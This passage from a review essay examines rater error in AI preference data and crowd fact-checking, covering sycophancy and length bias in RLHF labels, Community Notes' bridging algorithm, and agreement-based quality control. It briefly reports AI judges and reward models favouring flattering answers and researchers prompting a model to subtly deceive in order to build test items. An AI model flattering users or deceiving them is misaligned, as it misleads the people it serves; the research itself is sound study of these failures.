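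The agreement feature is broader than sycophancy, because GPT-4 judged which answer better fitted the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". If the user is vegetarian, for example, a rater is right to choose a vegetarian recipe over one for beef stew. The regression therefore shows that raters reward answers that suit the user, and some unknown part of this effect is error.

To test cases with a correct answer, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. In each conversation, the user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One answer explained why the user was wrong, and the other argued persuasively that the user was right. Five crowd workers compared each pair, for a total of 1,330 comparisons. They had not written the questions, could not consult outside sources and had almost no instructions except to say which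 answer was better.

People tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues examined individual choices and the majority choice in each group of five, and they mention combining more people's preferences as one way to improve reward models. That should work only for misconceptions that most raters recognize.

The false answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 attempts and used a reward model to pick the best. Another AI model, rather than people, rated the difficulty of each statement. Sharma and colleagues also concede that some of the "misconceptions" may be true, in which case the raters who sided with the user were right.

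The study cannot show whether raters were deferring to the user, because every conversation included the user's opinion and there was no neutral version for comparison. A rater who believed a false explanation of why veins look blue would probably have chosen it even if the user had asked the question without giving an opinion. The result is good evidence that raters can share a factual mistake, but weaker evidence that they reward agreement with the user itself.

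### Raters who were indifferent to flattery

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, varied how much an answer agreed with the user while trying to keep everything else the same. They generated 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each question to validate the user's view and mirror their language, then rewrote the result to remove the agreeable wording. For each pair, three Prolific raters who had passed a test for AI-related tasks chose an answer or declared a tie and explained their decision.

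The human raters chose the sycophantic version about half the time. Three AI models that judged the same pairs chose it roughly 75 to 85% of the time, so findings about AI judges may not apply to people.

Agreement between the human raters was also about what chance would produce. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three raters choosing at random would average 75% on this measure, and the human raters averaged 74.1%. On these pairs, at least, the raters showed no sign of a strong shared preference in either direction.

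A weak effect could have gone undetected, because only 85 of the pairs produced a clear majority and the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. The effect in Anthropic's data, at most six points, is smaller than that margin. The task also differed from the one with misconceptions. Whether modern art is lazy is a matter of opinion, and the rewriting added validation rather than false claims. Raters who recognize flattery may still believe a well-written false claim.

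The studies also differ in who asked the question. In Anthropic's early interface, which Lambert reproduces, the rater held the conversation and then chose between the answers. The raters in the two experiments judged other people's conversations. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias towards the user is stronger when the same person writes the question and labels the answers, because that person is more likely to hold the belief at issue. The stronger evidence of agreement in Anthropic's data fits this conjecture, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it, and none compared the two arrangements directly.

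Separating the two roles would be a simple precaution for single questions, but Lambert considers it impractical for longer conversations because someone has to choose an answer before the conversation can continue. Separating the roles would also not help with misconceptions that most of the new raters share.

### Length and formatting

Raters often prefer longer answers. In data from Hosking and colleagues, quality scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. Raters may be taking length as a sign of effort, but a longer answer may also include a step or a warning that the shorter one lacks. Lamparth and colleagues say that features such as length are partly informative about quality.

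Bharadwaj and colleagues separated length from content by telling GPT-4o to make answers longer and change nothing else. Human raters chose the longer version in 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority (33.7%), while reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. People apparently dislike padding when they see it next to a tighter version of the same answer, so at least some of their usual preference for long answers is probably a preference for what the extra words contain. Raters also disliked unnecessary jargon, choosing the more technical version 20.9% of the time.

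Formatting had the opposite result. Reward models chose the more structured version of an answer, typically one with a list, in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. But the instructions asked raters to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" of the answers, so preferring lists was a legitimate response to the task. It would have been an error only if the requester had asked which answer was more accurate or complete.

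The preference for structured answers is weaker in ordinary training data, where answers differ in many ways. In 2,500 pairs sampled from a collection that developers use to train reward models, the structured answer won 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat these labels as human choices, but the collection merges several datasets, so the figure may not reflect human choices alone.

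Style also affects public rankings of chatbots. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, put a question to two models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks models by these votes. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang set out to separate style from substance in the votes. An adjustment of this kind adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

ln[P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = s_A − s_B + γ(z_A − z_B),

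where s is the strength of each model, z is a feature such as the length of its answer, and γ is the effect of that feature on votes. Suppose that two models win equally often when their answers are equally long, but one usually writes more and wins 60% of its contests against the other. The unadjusted ranking puts it ahead, and the adjusted ranking places the two level.

An adjusted ranking estimates how models would compare if their answers had the same style. It does not show that the voters were wrong. If the first model wins because its longer answers include a step that the other model leaves out, the formula attributes a real advantage to length and removes it from the model's score. To measure how often voters erred, someone would have to check whether the extra text helped.

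Correcting for length can also worsen another shortcut, confident wording. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a reward model in place of raters and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each additional word fragment. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither of these two changes occurred without the penalty. Hosking and colleagues found that raters are more likely to miss errors in confident answers, so a developer who asked a crowd to check the new answers would face that problem.

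### Rechecking Anthropic's preference pairs

A more direct way to look for mistakes is to have new raters judge old pairs. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, using the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had analysed. They trained a reward model on 15,000 pairs, then estimated how much each label worsened the model's predictions on a separate set of pairs in which the better answer was shorter. A label that favoured a long but poor answer should do particular harm on such a set. They selected the 100 most harmful labels and, for comparison, 100 random ones. They repeated the procedure for sycophancy, with pairs in which the better answer was less sycophantic.

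Four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, judged which answer in each pair was more helpful and honest. They did not know the original labels and could declare a tie.

| Pairs | New judgement contradicts the label | New judgement supports the label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random, length experiment | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Flagged for sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
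| Random, sycophancy experiment | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The flagged labels were wrong far more often than the random ones by this standard, so the method found more than noise. But the 100 flagged labels are less than 1% of the training pairs, and the researchers chose them because they looked suspicious, so the 47% and 55% do not estimate how common these biases are. The random samples give a better idea of the overall error rate, but that rate includes mistakes that have nothing to do with length or flattery.

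The two random samples also differ by 20 percentage points, which is more than chance would normally produce. They came from separately prepared training sets, which may explain some of the difference. The four judges may also have applied a different standard in the second experiment. With only four judges, a habit shared by two or three of them could shift the count considerably, and there were no gold labels to check whether the judges or the original raters were right.

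Min and colleagues describe the results as evidence that bias among raters is not uncommon. The flagged pairs support this for length, where the contrast with the random sample is largest. However, the pairs do not show that other raters would have made the same choice, because a single preference label could reflect either a shared shortcut or one person's mistake. Testing this would require several new raters from the original crowd for each flagged pair. If most of them also chose the long or flattering answer, and better-informed judges still rejected it, the error would be shared.

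## Partisan errors in crowd fact-checking and aggregation across viewpoints

Raters who share a political outlook can misjudge a news story in the same direction, much as raters' political beliefs predicted how they labelled prejudiced posts. Adding more raters from the same side does not remove that error. But people with opposite loyalties may err the other way, so giving both sides equal weight can cancel some of each side's error. Social media companies have a reason to try this. Professional fact-checkers are reliable but cannot keep up with the volume of posts, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025).

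### Balanced crowds and professional fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) examined 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 US raters on Mechanical Turk saw only headlines and opening sentences. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups of these raters correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another. MIT News reported that the crowd's ratings cost about $0.90 per story.

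*Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) explains why this comparison favors the crowd. Allen and colleagues scored the crowd against the average of three fact-checkers but scored each fact-checker against one colleague. An average is easier to predict than one person's ratings, because some of the individual noise cancels. Among four journalists whom Resnick and colleagues recruited, one journalist's ratings correlated at 0.65 with another's but at 0.73 with the average of the other three. When both are scored the same way, fifty of the raters in the Facebook study do slightly worse than one fact-checker, which is still a good result given that the raters had not opened the articles.

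*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) is less favourable to crowds, concluding that ordinary users cannot effectively identify false news in real time. The researchers had ordinary users and journalists rate popular articles within three days of publication. Most of the 135 articles they analysed came from low-quality sites. A majority vote of 25 random users matched the journalists' majority verdict on 62% of the articles, compared with 69% for a single journalist. With so few articles, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so Resnick and colleagues warn that the difference could easily be due to chance. Timing may also matter, because raters in the Facebook study judged articles that were weeks or months old, and by then other outlets may have corrected a false story.

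### Raters who looked for evidence

Resnick and colleagues reused articles from both studies, 368 in all. Raters on Mechanical Turk scored each one from 1 (not misleading at all) to 7 (false or extremely misleading). One group only read the article. Another also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. Instead of searching, a third group reviewed up to four of those links, chosen to include the ones most popular among liberals, moderates and conservatives. In each group, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated each article. The researchers correlated the liberals' average scores with the conservatives' across articles.

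| Articles | Read only | Own search | Links found by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| From the Facebook study | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| – political | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| – not political | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| From the real-time study | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Some of the increase comes from less noise in individual ratings, which would raise the correlation between any two groups. If two raters' scores correlate at r on average, the averages of two random groups of k raters should correlate at

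kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

Among raters who only read the articles, r was about 0.42, so the averages of two random groups of 18 would correlate at about 0.93. The correlation between the liberal and conservative averages fell 0.11 short of that. The shortfall was about 0.06 among raters who searched and 0.05 among those who reviewed links, so evidence seems to have removed about half of the partisan gap across the whole collection. It made the most difference for political articles from Facebook and hardly any for articles from the real-time study.

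A correlation does not detect shared mistakes or constant differences, so Resnick and colleagues also calculated how many crowd raters it took to predict one journalist's scores as accurately as a panel of one, two or three other journalists could.

| Panel to match | Read only | Own search | Links found by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One journalist | 7.7 raters | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Two journalists | more than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
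| Three journalists | more than 54 | 15.2 | more than 54 |

Liberal and conservative raters agreed most when they reviewed links that other people had found, yet large groups of these raters predicted the journalists' judgments less well than equally large groups who had searched for themselves. Resnick and colleagues suggest that reading the same links gave raters the same errors. If so, the procedure that produced the most agreement between liberals and conservatives also made them share more errors.

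The benefit of searching may be smaller than it looks. Only 28% of the people assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those assigned only to read, so the remaining searchers may have been more diligent than the remaining readers. The estimate of 15.2 raters is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 53. On the political articles from Facebook, even 54 raters who searched could not match three journalists.

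Journalists may make partisan errors too. Four liberals who had only read the articles could match one journalist, but 18 conservatives could not. The liberals may have been more accurate, or the journalists may have shared their bias, and Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which. The result also depends on which professionals the raters are compared with. On the Facebook articles, 18 conservatives who had only read them could not match one of the four journalists, but about eight could match one of the fact-checkers from the earlier study.

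t'Serstevens, Cerina and Piccillo (2024), in *Fake News Detection via Wisdom of Synthetic & Representative Crowds*, show how much can depend on whose ratings count. They had 2,030 Americans rate the accuracy of 5,513 tweets about COVID-19, with about eight ratings per tweet, and then estimated which users were most likely to share false ones. Democrats' odds of sharing them were between 4% and 57% lower than the average user's. When Republican raters alone decided what was false, Republicans had the lower odds, by between 2% and 51%. Democrats still shared less when the two parties' ratings had equal weight. That does not make the balanced result correct, because equal weights cancel only errors of equal size in opposite directions.

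Resnick and colleagues describe each rating as the sum of the truth, an offset common to the rater's group, and individual noise. Call the two groups' offsets for an article d_L and d_C. As a balanced crowd grows, the error in its average approaches

(d_L + d_C) / 2.

If liberals rate an article one point too misleading and conservatives rate it one point too reliable, the errors cancel in the average. If both rate it too reliable, by one point and half a point, the average is 0.75 points too reliable. The effective number of raters on either side may also be small, since people who follow the same news sources tend to make the same mistakes.

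### Volunteers who choose what to check

In these experiments, the researchers chose which articles people rated and recruited both sides in equal numbers. Twitter, now X, did neither when it launched Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes, in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The raters are therefore judging a note's helpfulness, which is not quite the same as its truth. YouTube, TikTok and Meta have since launched similar programmes, according to *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026).

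Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) analysed Birdwatch data in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other*. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), who worked on the programme at Twitter, summarise this line of research in *Birdwatch* as showing that contributors tended to evaluate content from the opposing political side and leave content from their own side alone. Contributors may also see different posts, because most notes and ratings come from volunteers who come across a post during normal use of Twitter.

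Fact-checks can be accurate even when contributors mainly check their opponents. If both sides do this, people with a motive to find mistakes will examine each side's posts. But the amount of scrutiny each side receives then depends on the volunteers' politics. If 70% of contributors lean left and everyone challenges only posts from the other side, posts from the right will attract 70% of the notes even if both sides mislead equally often. Volunteers may also rate a weak note as helpful because they dislike its target. The first version of Birdwatch showed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable, so a note could qualify with support from one side alone if few people from the other side rated it.

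### Separating helpfulness from viewpoint

Twitter replaced this rule with bridging-based aggregation, which scores a note by the support it gets across opposed groups of raters. The algorithm does not know anyone's party. It infers viewpoints from the ratings, using matrix factorisation, a technique that online shops and film services use to predict what a customer will like. Count "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The model predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

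rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n.

The constant μ reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and i_u reflects how generous this rater is. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on the same line of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The last term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after the model has accounted for viewpoint and generosity, and it determines whether the note is published. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, Twitter shows a note if i_n is at least 0.40, labels it "not helpful" if i_n is −0.08 or lower, and otherwise labels it as needing more ratings.

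The computer estimates all these numbers together by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty for values far from zero:

0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²).

The penalty on i_n is five times as heavy as the one on f_n, so the model attributes approval to shared viewpoint where it can. It uses only notes with at least five ratings and raters who have rated at least ten notes. After a first round, the algorithm drops raters whose early ratings matched its provisional verdicts less than two thirds of the time. It also drops raters who wrote poorly rated notes, then fits the model again. These filters removed about half of the raters.

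For a small example, suppose that the model has already placed left-leaning raters at f_u = 1 and right-leaning raters at f_u = −1. Let i_u be 0 for everyone and μ be 0.35. A note that sneers at a Republican senator receives 100 ratings. All 90 left-leaning raters call it helpful and all ten right-leaning raters call it unhelpful. The model reproduces these ratings with i_n = 0.15 and f_n = 0.50:

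left: 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1

right: 0.35 + 0.15 − 0.50 = 0

A plainer note about a misquoted statistic receives 20 ratings, ten from each side, and eight raters on each side call it helpful. Its factor is 0 and its i_n is 0.45, because 0.35 + 0.45 = 0.80. (The penalties change these values by less than 0.01.) The old rule would have published the sneering note, which has 90% approval, but not the plainer one, whose 80% approval is below the threshold. The new rule publishes only the plainer note, although it has 16 favourable votes and the sneering note has 90.

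In this simplified case, i_n is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus μ, so the two sides count equally however many raters each supplies. If only the 90 left-leaning raters had voted, the model could not distinguish a helpful note from a partisan one. Because of the unequal penalties, it would attribute five sixths of the unexplained approval to viewpoint, and i_n would be 0.11. Real raters are spread along the line rather than grouped at two points, but the same principle applies.

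A note can pass the rule without majority support on both sides. With μ at 0.35, it needs an average approval rate of 75%, so a note that everyone on one side likes needs support from only half of the other side.

### Tests on Twitter users

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on people who did not belong to Birdwatch. In December 2021 they surveyed 7,387 Twitter users about 38 notes that at least one of eight candidate algorithms had ranked among the best. They randomly assigned some people to see only the tweet and others to see the tweet with its note, then asked whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. Notes chosen by the 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%, the same as the tested notes overall, while notes chosen by matrix factorisation reduced it by 41%. Another group rated the notes. The share who found notes helpful was higher for matrix factorisation than for the simpler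 methods, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

The researchers used this survey to choose their algorithm, so luck may have inflated that algorithm's result. In a new survey of 15,935 users in April 2022, notes reduced agreement by 26%. That survey used notes with scores somewhat below the publication threshold, which may also have weakened the effect. It did not compare the algorithm with the 84% rule, so the evidence that bridging works better than simple voting comes from the few dozen notes in the first survey. The algorithm also did not remove the partisan gap in how people received the notes. Nearly 80% of Democrats found them helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

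Twitter also ran an experiment during normal use of the site, showing notes to a randomly chosen group of users. These users liked or retweeted the annotated posts 25 to 34% less often than users who did not see the notes.

None of these tests checked whether the notes were true. Wojcik and colleagues call a note informative if people who see it are less likely to agree with the tweet. By that measure, a persuasive but false note on an accurate tweet would count as informative. Contributors had chosen which tweets to annotate, and the researchers describe those tweets only as potentially misleading. The results show only that bridging selects notes that persuade people in both parties, as Twitter designed it to do.

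The survey results also depended on the question asked. Notes made people less likely to agree with a tweet's main claim, but had no significant effect on whether they called the tweet accurate. Wojcik and colleagues speculate that some people accept that the specific claim is wrong but still call the tweet accurate because they think it expresses a larger truth. A requester who asked only about accuracy would have concluded that the notes had no effect.

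### Mistakes that both sides make and truths that one side rejects

*Rescuing Counterspeech* (Peng and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the clearest argument for expecting bridging to favour the truth. Suppose group A tends to believe a false claim and group B tends to disbelieve it. A note that only A likes probably repeats the claim, while a note that only B likes may be correct but will not persuade the people who believe the claim. If both groups approve, B's approval suggests that the note contradicts the claim, and A's approval suggests that believers find it convincing.

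The argument assumes that one of the groups already disbelieves the false claim. Political opponents share many misconceptions, and in those cases neither group does. Suppose someone posts, correctly, that the Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon, and a note wrongly says that it is. If 90% of raters on each side find the note helpful, its i_n, calculated as in the earlier example, is 0.55, higher than for the accurate note about the statistic. Wojcik and colleagues recognise that large groups may approve misleading notes that fit their existing beliefs, and that nothing guarantees a minimum level of accuracy.

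Bridging can also keep a true note from appearing. If all the raters on one side and 40% on the other find it helpful, i_n is 0.35. The note will "need more ratings", but more ratings in the same proportions will never lift it over the threshold. Wojcik and colleagues say that they accepted missing some good notes to show fewer bad ones. They also warn that an algorithm that depends on agreement across parties might work mainly on trivial topics, although they had seen good notes on contentious ones.

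In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the basic model to more recent data, with 212.9 million public ratings of 2.33 million notes as of June 2026. They used keywords to sort some of the notes by topic. The middle column gives the average distance of each topic's notes from the neutral point on the political axis.

| Topic | Average political distance | Notes published |
|---|---|---|
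| Scams and fraud | 0.27 | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 0.28 | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.31 | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 0.44 | 9.0% |
| Climate | 0.48 | 8.7% |
| Elections | 0.50 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 0.53 | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 0.40 | 6.3% |

Notes on divisive topics seldom appear. Bridging may be withholding true notes that one side dislikes, but contributors may also write worse notes about elections than about scams, or attach them to posts that express opinions and need no correction. The publication rate alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study of 13 countries by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who conclude that the system moderates polarising content too little around elections. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) also argue in *The trust-consensus paradox* that decentralised fact-checking struggles with polarising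 topics.

### A second line of division

The formula can represent only one kind of disagreement. Wojcik and colleagues chose a single factor because they had little data and a second one added almost no explanatory power. The models that X now uses still have one factor, which places each rater on a line, but they are fitted to far more data. Andreou and Sirivianos therefore tested whether one factor is enough. They hid 2% of the ratings, fitted the model with different numbers of factors, and measured its typical error in predicting the hidden ratings.

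| Factors | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.377 |
| One | 0.309 |
| Two | 0.290 |
| Three | 0.289 |

The second factor improved the model about a quarter as much as the first did, and the third hardly at all. When the researchers shuffled the ratings at random, the second factor no longer helped. They also fitted rater positions without any notes about COVID or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings on those topics. The second factor improved these predictions more than the first did, so it must capture something general about the raters and not just the notes' topics.

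Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first axis as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. The second label is more tentative. Nobody asked the raters whom they trust, so it rests mainly on which topics lie far out on the axis, especially COVID and Ukraine. Part of the axis may reflect region or language. The test on missing topics also did not establish that the dimension it found was the same one.

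Notes that divide raters on the second axis are much less likely to be published. Among notes that barely split raters politically and had at least 100 ratings, X published 71.5% of those closest to neutral on the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it. Adding a second factor would not get the unpublished notes published under the present rule, because their i_n was low in the two-factor model as well. The second factor would show who supports such a note, but X would still have to decide whether that support should count.

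The missing axis matters because a false note can qualify for publication when most raters on both left and right share the same error. Suppose that, on each side, 90% of raters who distrust health agencies find a false note about a vaccine helpful, compared with 30% of those who trust them. If 85% of the raters on each side are distrustful, the approval rate is 81% on both sides. Because left and right don't differ, a one-factor model that represents only that divide would give the note an i_n of 0.46 with μ at 0.35, enough for publication. A model that also represented trust would weight the distrustful and the trusting equally, giving 60% approval and an i_n of 0.25.

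The two-factor model would also withhold a true note that trusting raters support, even where those raters are in the majority. Andreou and Sirivianos point out that requiring agreement on both axes would be stricter than the present rule, while requiring agreement on either axis would be more lenient, but they don't choose between the two. A stricter rule would stop more errors that come from an unbalanced pool, but it would show even fewer notes.

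### Raters who track helpfulness more closely

Goyal, Arora and Goel keep the single political axis and change how much each rater counts. In the standard model, once viewpoint and generosity are accounted for, a careful rater and one who votes at random have equal influence on i_n. The quality-sensitive variant multiplies the note's helpfulness by a number ρ_u for each rater:

rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u·i_n + f_u·f_n.

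A value of ρ_u near 1 means that the rater responds to helpful notes about as strongly as the average person, and a value near 0 means that helpfulness makes no difference to their vote. Let d be what remains of a rating after subtracting μ, i_u and f_u·f_n. The standard model estimates i_n from a plain average of these remainders. The variant weights them:

i_n = Σ ρ_u·d / (Σ ρ_u² + λ),

where λ is a small penalty. A more obvious approach would give extra weight to raters whose votes the model predicts well, but Goyal and colleagues found that this rewards committed partisans, who are highly predictable. The new weights have only a weak relation to how partisan a rater is. Most raters keep roughly their old influence, and the least sensitive 1% fall to less than half of it.

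Goyal and colleagues tested the variant on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. They estimated each note's helpfulness from its first few ratings or from a small random sample, then compared that estimate with a later one based on many more ratings. On random samples, the variant needed 26 to 40% fewer ratings than the standard model to reach the same accuracy. Where the standard model needed 40 ratings, the variant needed about 30.

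"Accuracy" here means agreement with a later estimate from the same model. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a consistently wrong model could score well by settling quickly on its own wrong answer, so they also simulated ratings with known helpfulness scores. With 30% bad raters, the variant's squared error was 0.143, compared with 0.194 for the standard model. But these bad raters voted by ideology, at random, or always the same way. None shared a false belief with the good raters, so the simulation did not test the kind of error that bridging is least able to correct.

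The variant might even make such an error harder to correct, because a rater who rejects notes that rest on a misconception both parties share will appear less sensitive to quality and lose influence.

Organised groups can also try to raise or lower the scores of particular notes. Requiring support from both sides gives the system some protection, but simulations that Andreou and Sirivianos cite suggest it remains vulnerable to small coordinated groups. In simulated attacks by Goyal and colleagues, the quality-sensitive variant reduced but did not eliminate the effect on the targeted notes.

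### How many notes appear, and how late

In the June 2026 data, X had published 10.85% of the notes that Andreou and Sirivianos analysed. The share of all notes published is probably lower, because the analysis leaves out those with fewer than five ratings. Among notes with at least 50 ratings, X had published 18.3%. Having more ratings may help a note get published, but publication may also bring in more ratings, since a published note reaches more people who can rate it.

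A shortage of raters accounts for some of the missing notes. X published 7.8% of notes in Greek, which had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%, slightly above the overall rate. Hindi was the only one of ten language groups that stayed below the overall rate after this adjustment. The researchers therefore recommend recruiting more raters rather than lowering the threshold for small languages. Even in large languages, relatively few people supply most of the ratings. The most active tenth of raters supplied 61.5% of all ratings, so a habit common among them could affect many notes.

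Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that notes often appear only after a misleading post has done most of its spreading. Peng and Grimmelmann reach a similar conclusion from earlier evidence and suggest that the algorithm may require too many votes. The quality-sensitive variant would shorten the wait somewhat. If a note collects ten ratings an hour, needing 30 instead of 40 saves one hour, which could matter for a post that spreads within a day. The variant would not help a note that hardly anyone rates.

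The evidence on accuracy is more encouraging but incomplete. Peng and Grimmelmann report that early studies found the published corrections to be accurate. Such studies examine only published notes, and about nine in ten notes with enough ratings are not published. To learn how often bridging blocks accurate notes, researchers would also have to check a sample of the unpublished ones. The checkers would need some independence from both political camps, and Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone could assign truth labels to political notes without criticism from at least one camp.

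## How agreement-based quality control can strengthen a majority error

Community Notes discards raters whose early votes often differ from its provisional verdicts. Most labelling projects use some such control, because some raters click at random and requesters seldom have known answers for more than a few items. A requester may hide test questions with known answers among the items, remove raters who often disagree with the majority, give more weight to raters who seem accurate, or keep collecting votes on an item until one label is far enough ahead. All of these controls except the test questions use agreement as a sign of accuracy. This works when bad raters make unrelated mistakes, but it reinforces the error when most raters make the same one.

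### Ten raters and a misleading cue

Suppose ten raters label the same 100 items, choosing between two labels. All ten are right on 80 items. The other 20 contain a misleading cue, such as a quoted insult that looks like abuse. Seven raters follow the cue and three do not. The majority label is right on 80% of the items, as is each of the seven raters, while the other three are right on all 100.

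A requester without gold labels sees only that the seven raters who share the error agree with the majority on every item, while the other three agree with it on 80% of items. A rule that removes anyone below 90% agreement therefore removes the three best raters.

| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 10 | 7 |
| Average agreement between two raters | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Items with any disagreement | 20 | 0 |
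| Accuracy of the majority label | 80% | 80% |

(On each misleading item, 24 of the 45 pairs of raters agree, which gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 24/45 = 0.91.)

The labels are no worse than before, but the requester can no longer use disagreement to find the errors. Before the removal, an expert who reviewed only the disputed items would have found all 20 errors. Afterwards, no items are disputed, and the requester may take the perfect agreement as a reason to skip the review.

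Removing raters can also lower accuracy. Suppose four of the seven are also wrong on ten of the easier items, where all ten raters vote six to four for the right label. Those four still agree with the majority on 90% of items, so they stay. After the three are removed, the vote on those ten items is four to three for the wrong label, and accuracy falls to 70%.

Some projects use the data to set the cut-off for flagging raters. In *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) mark a rater as a spammer if the rater's agreement scores fall outside the standard deviation for the task. They want to catch people who disagree constantly, not to punish disagreement with the majority. But if three of ten raters have the same agreement score and the other seven share a higher one, the three are about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, however small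 the gap, so the rule would mark them as spammers. Scores in a real crowd vary more, which would protect some dissenters, and Dumitrache and colleagues also check a sample by hand.

### Weights that favour the majority

Dawid-Skene estimation, which infers raters' error rates and the true labels together, has the same effect without removing anyone. Suppose that each label is correct for half of the plain items and half of the misleading ones, and that the algorithm starts from the majority vote. By that standard, the seven never err, and each of the three errs on ten of the 50 items in each class. To avoid estimates of exactly zero, add one right and one wrong answer to each count. A vote from one of the seven then multiplies the odds of its label by 51/1, and a vote from one of the three by 41/11, or about 3.7. On a misleading item, the odds in favour of the wrong label are

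51⁷ / 3.7³ ≈ 17 billion to one.

The next cycle starts from the same labels and produces the same weights. A different starting point would not solve the problem, because the data fit the majority's version better. If the majority is right, the model has to account for 60 errors (three raters on 20 items), compared with 140 if the three are right.

Giving each item its own difficulty does not help either. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a model called GLAD, in which the probability that a rater is right is

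1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)),

where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. A negative β could describe a misleading item, on which abler raters are wrong more often. But when there are only two labels, reversing the sign of β and swapping the item's true label leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. The votes alone cannot show whether a seven-to-three split comes from a fairly easy item or a misleading one.

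### Extra votes until the label looks certain

Suppose that a requester collects votes on an item until one label is at least 99% probable, assuming independent raters who are right 80% of the time. Each vote then multiplies the odds by four, so a lead of four votes is enough. On a plain item, the first four votes settle the matter. On a misleading item, each new rater has a 70% chance of following the cue, and the wrong label gets a four-vote lead first with probability

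1 / [1 + (0.3/0.7)⁴] = 0.967.

A single rater would have been wrong 70% of the time, while the rule collects about nine votes on average and is wrong 97% of the time. Raising the threshold to 99.9% requires a lead of five votes and increases the error rate to 98.6%.

*JABER* proves the general result. Let w measure how well raters can tell a right label from a wrong one, and let d measure how strongly a shared bias pushes them towards the label under review. If that label is wrong and the bias is active, a rater supports it with probability

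1 / (1 + exp(w − d)).

When d is greater than w, each judgement is more likely than not to support the wrong label. Anyone who assumes independence adds w to the log-odds of that label for each supporting judgement and subtracts w for each opposing one. Supporting judgements outnumber opposing ones in the long run, so confidence in the wrong label approaches certainty. In the example with a 70% chance of following the cue, 20 checks would typically produce 14 votes for the wrong label and six against, and someone assuming independence would put the odds in its favour at 4⁸, or 65,536 to one.

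Allowing for the bias prevents this false certainty but may not reveal the right answer. If d is exactly 2w, a wrong label that the bias favours gets as much support as a right label gets when the bias is absent. Suppose a label initially has a 70% chance of being right and the bias has a 25% chance of being active. Under the paper's model, confidence in the label then levels off at 87.5%, no matter how many more checks the requester buys.

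A fresh label can help to separate the two explanations. In a check, the rater says whether the current label is right, whereas for a fresh label, the rater chooses one without having to judge the current label. *JABER* proves that a fresh label helps if the ratio of bias to rater ability (d/w) is different from the ratio in a check. If raters tend to accept whatever label they see, hiding it should weaken the bias and make a fresh label useful. If the misleading cue is in the item itself, a fresh rater sees it too, and the new label may add no more than another check would.

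A fresh label failed in one of the paper's own cases. AI judges assessed 40 claims using background accounts that could contain planted mistakes. One claim denied that *The Hobbit* came out on 21 September 1937, and its account wrongly gave the date as 22 September. The initial label was correctly "false", but a check and a fresh label both favoured "true". The method gave this wrong label a 76% probability and, instead of accepting it, sent the claim to an arbiter that looked up its own evidence and restored the right answer.

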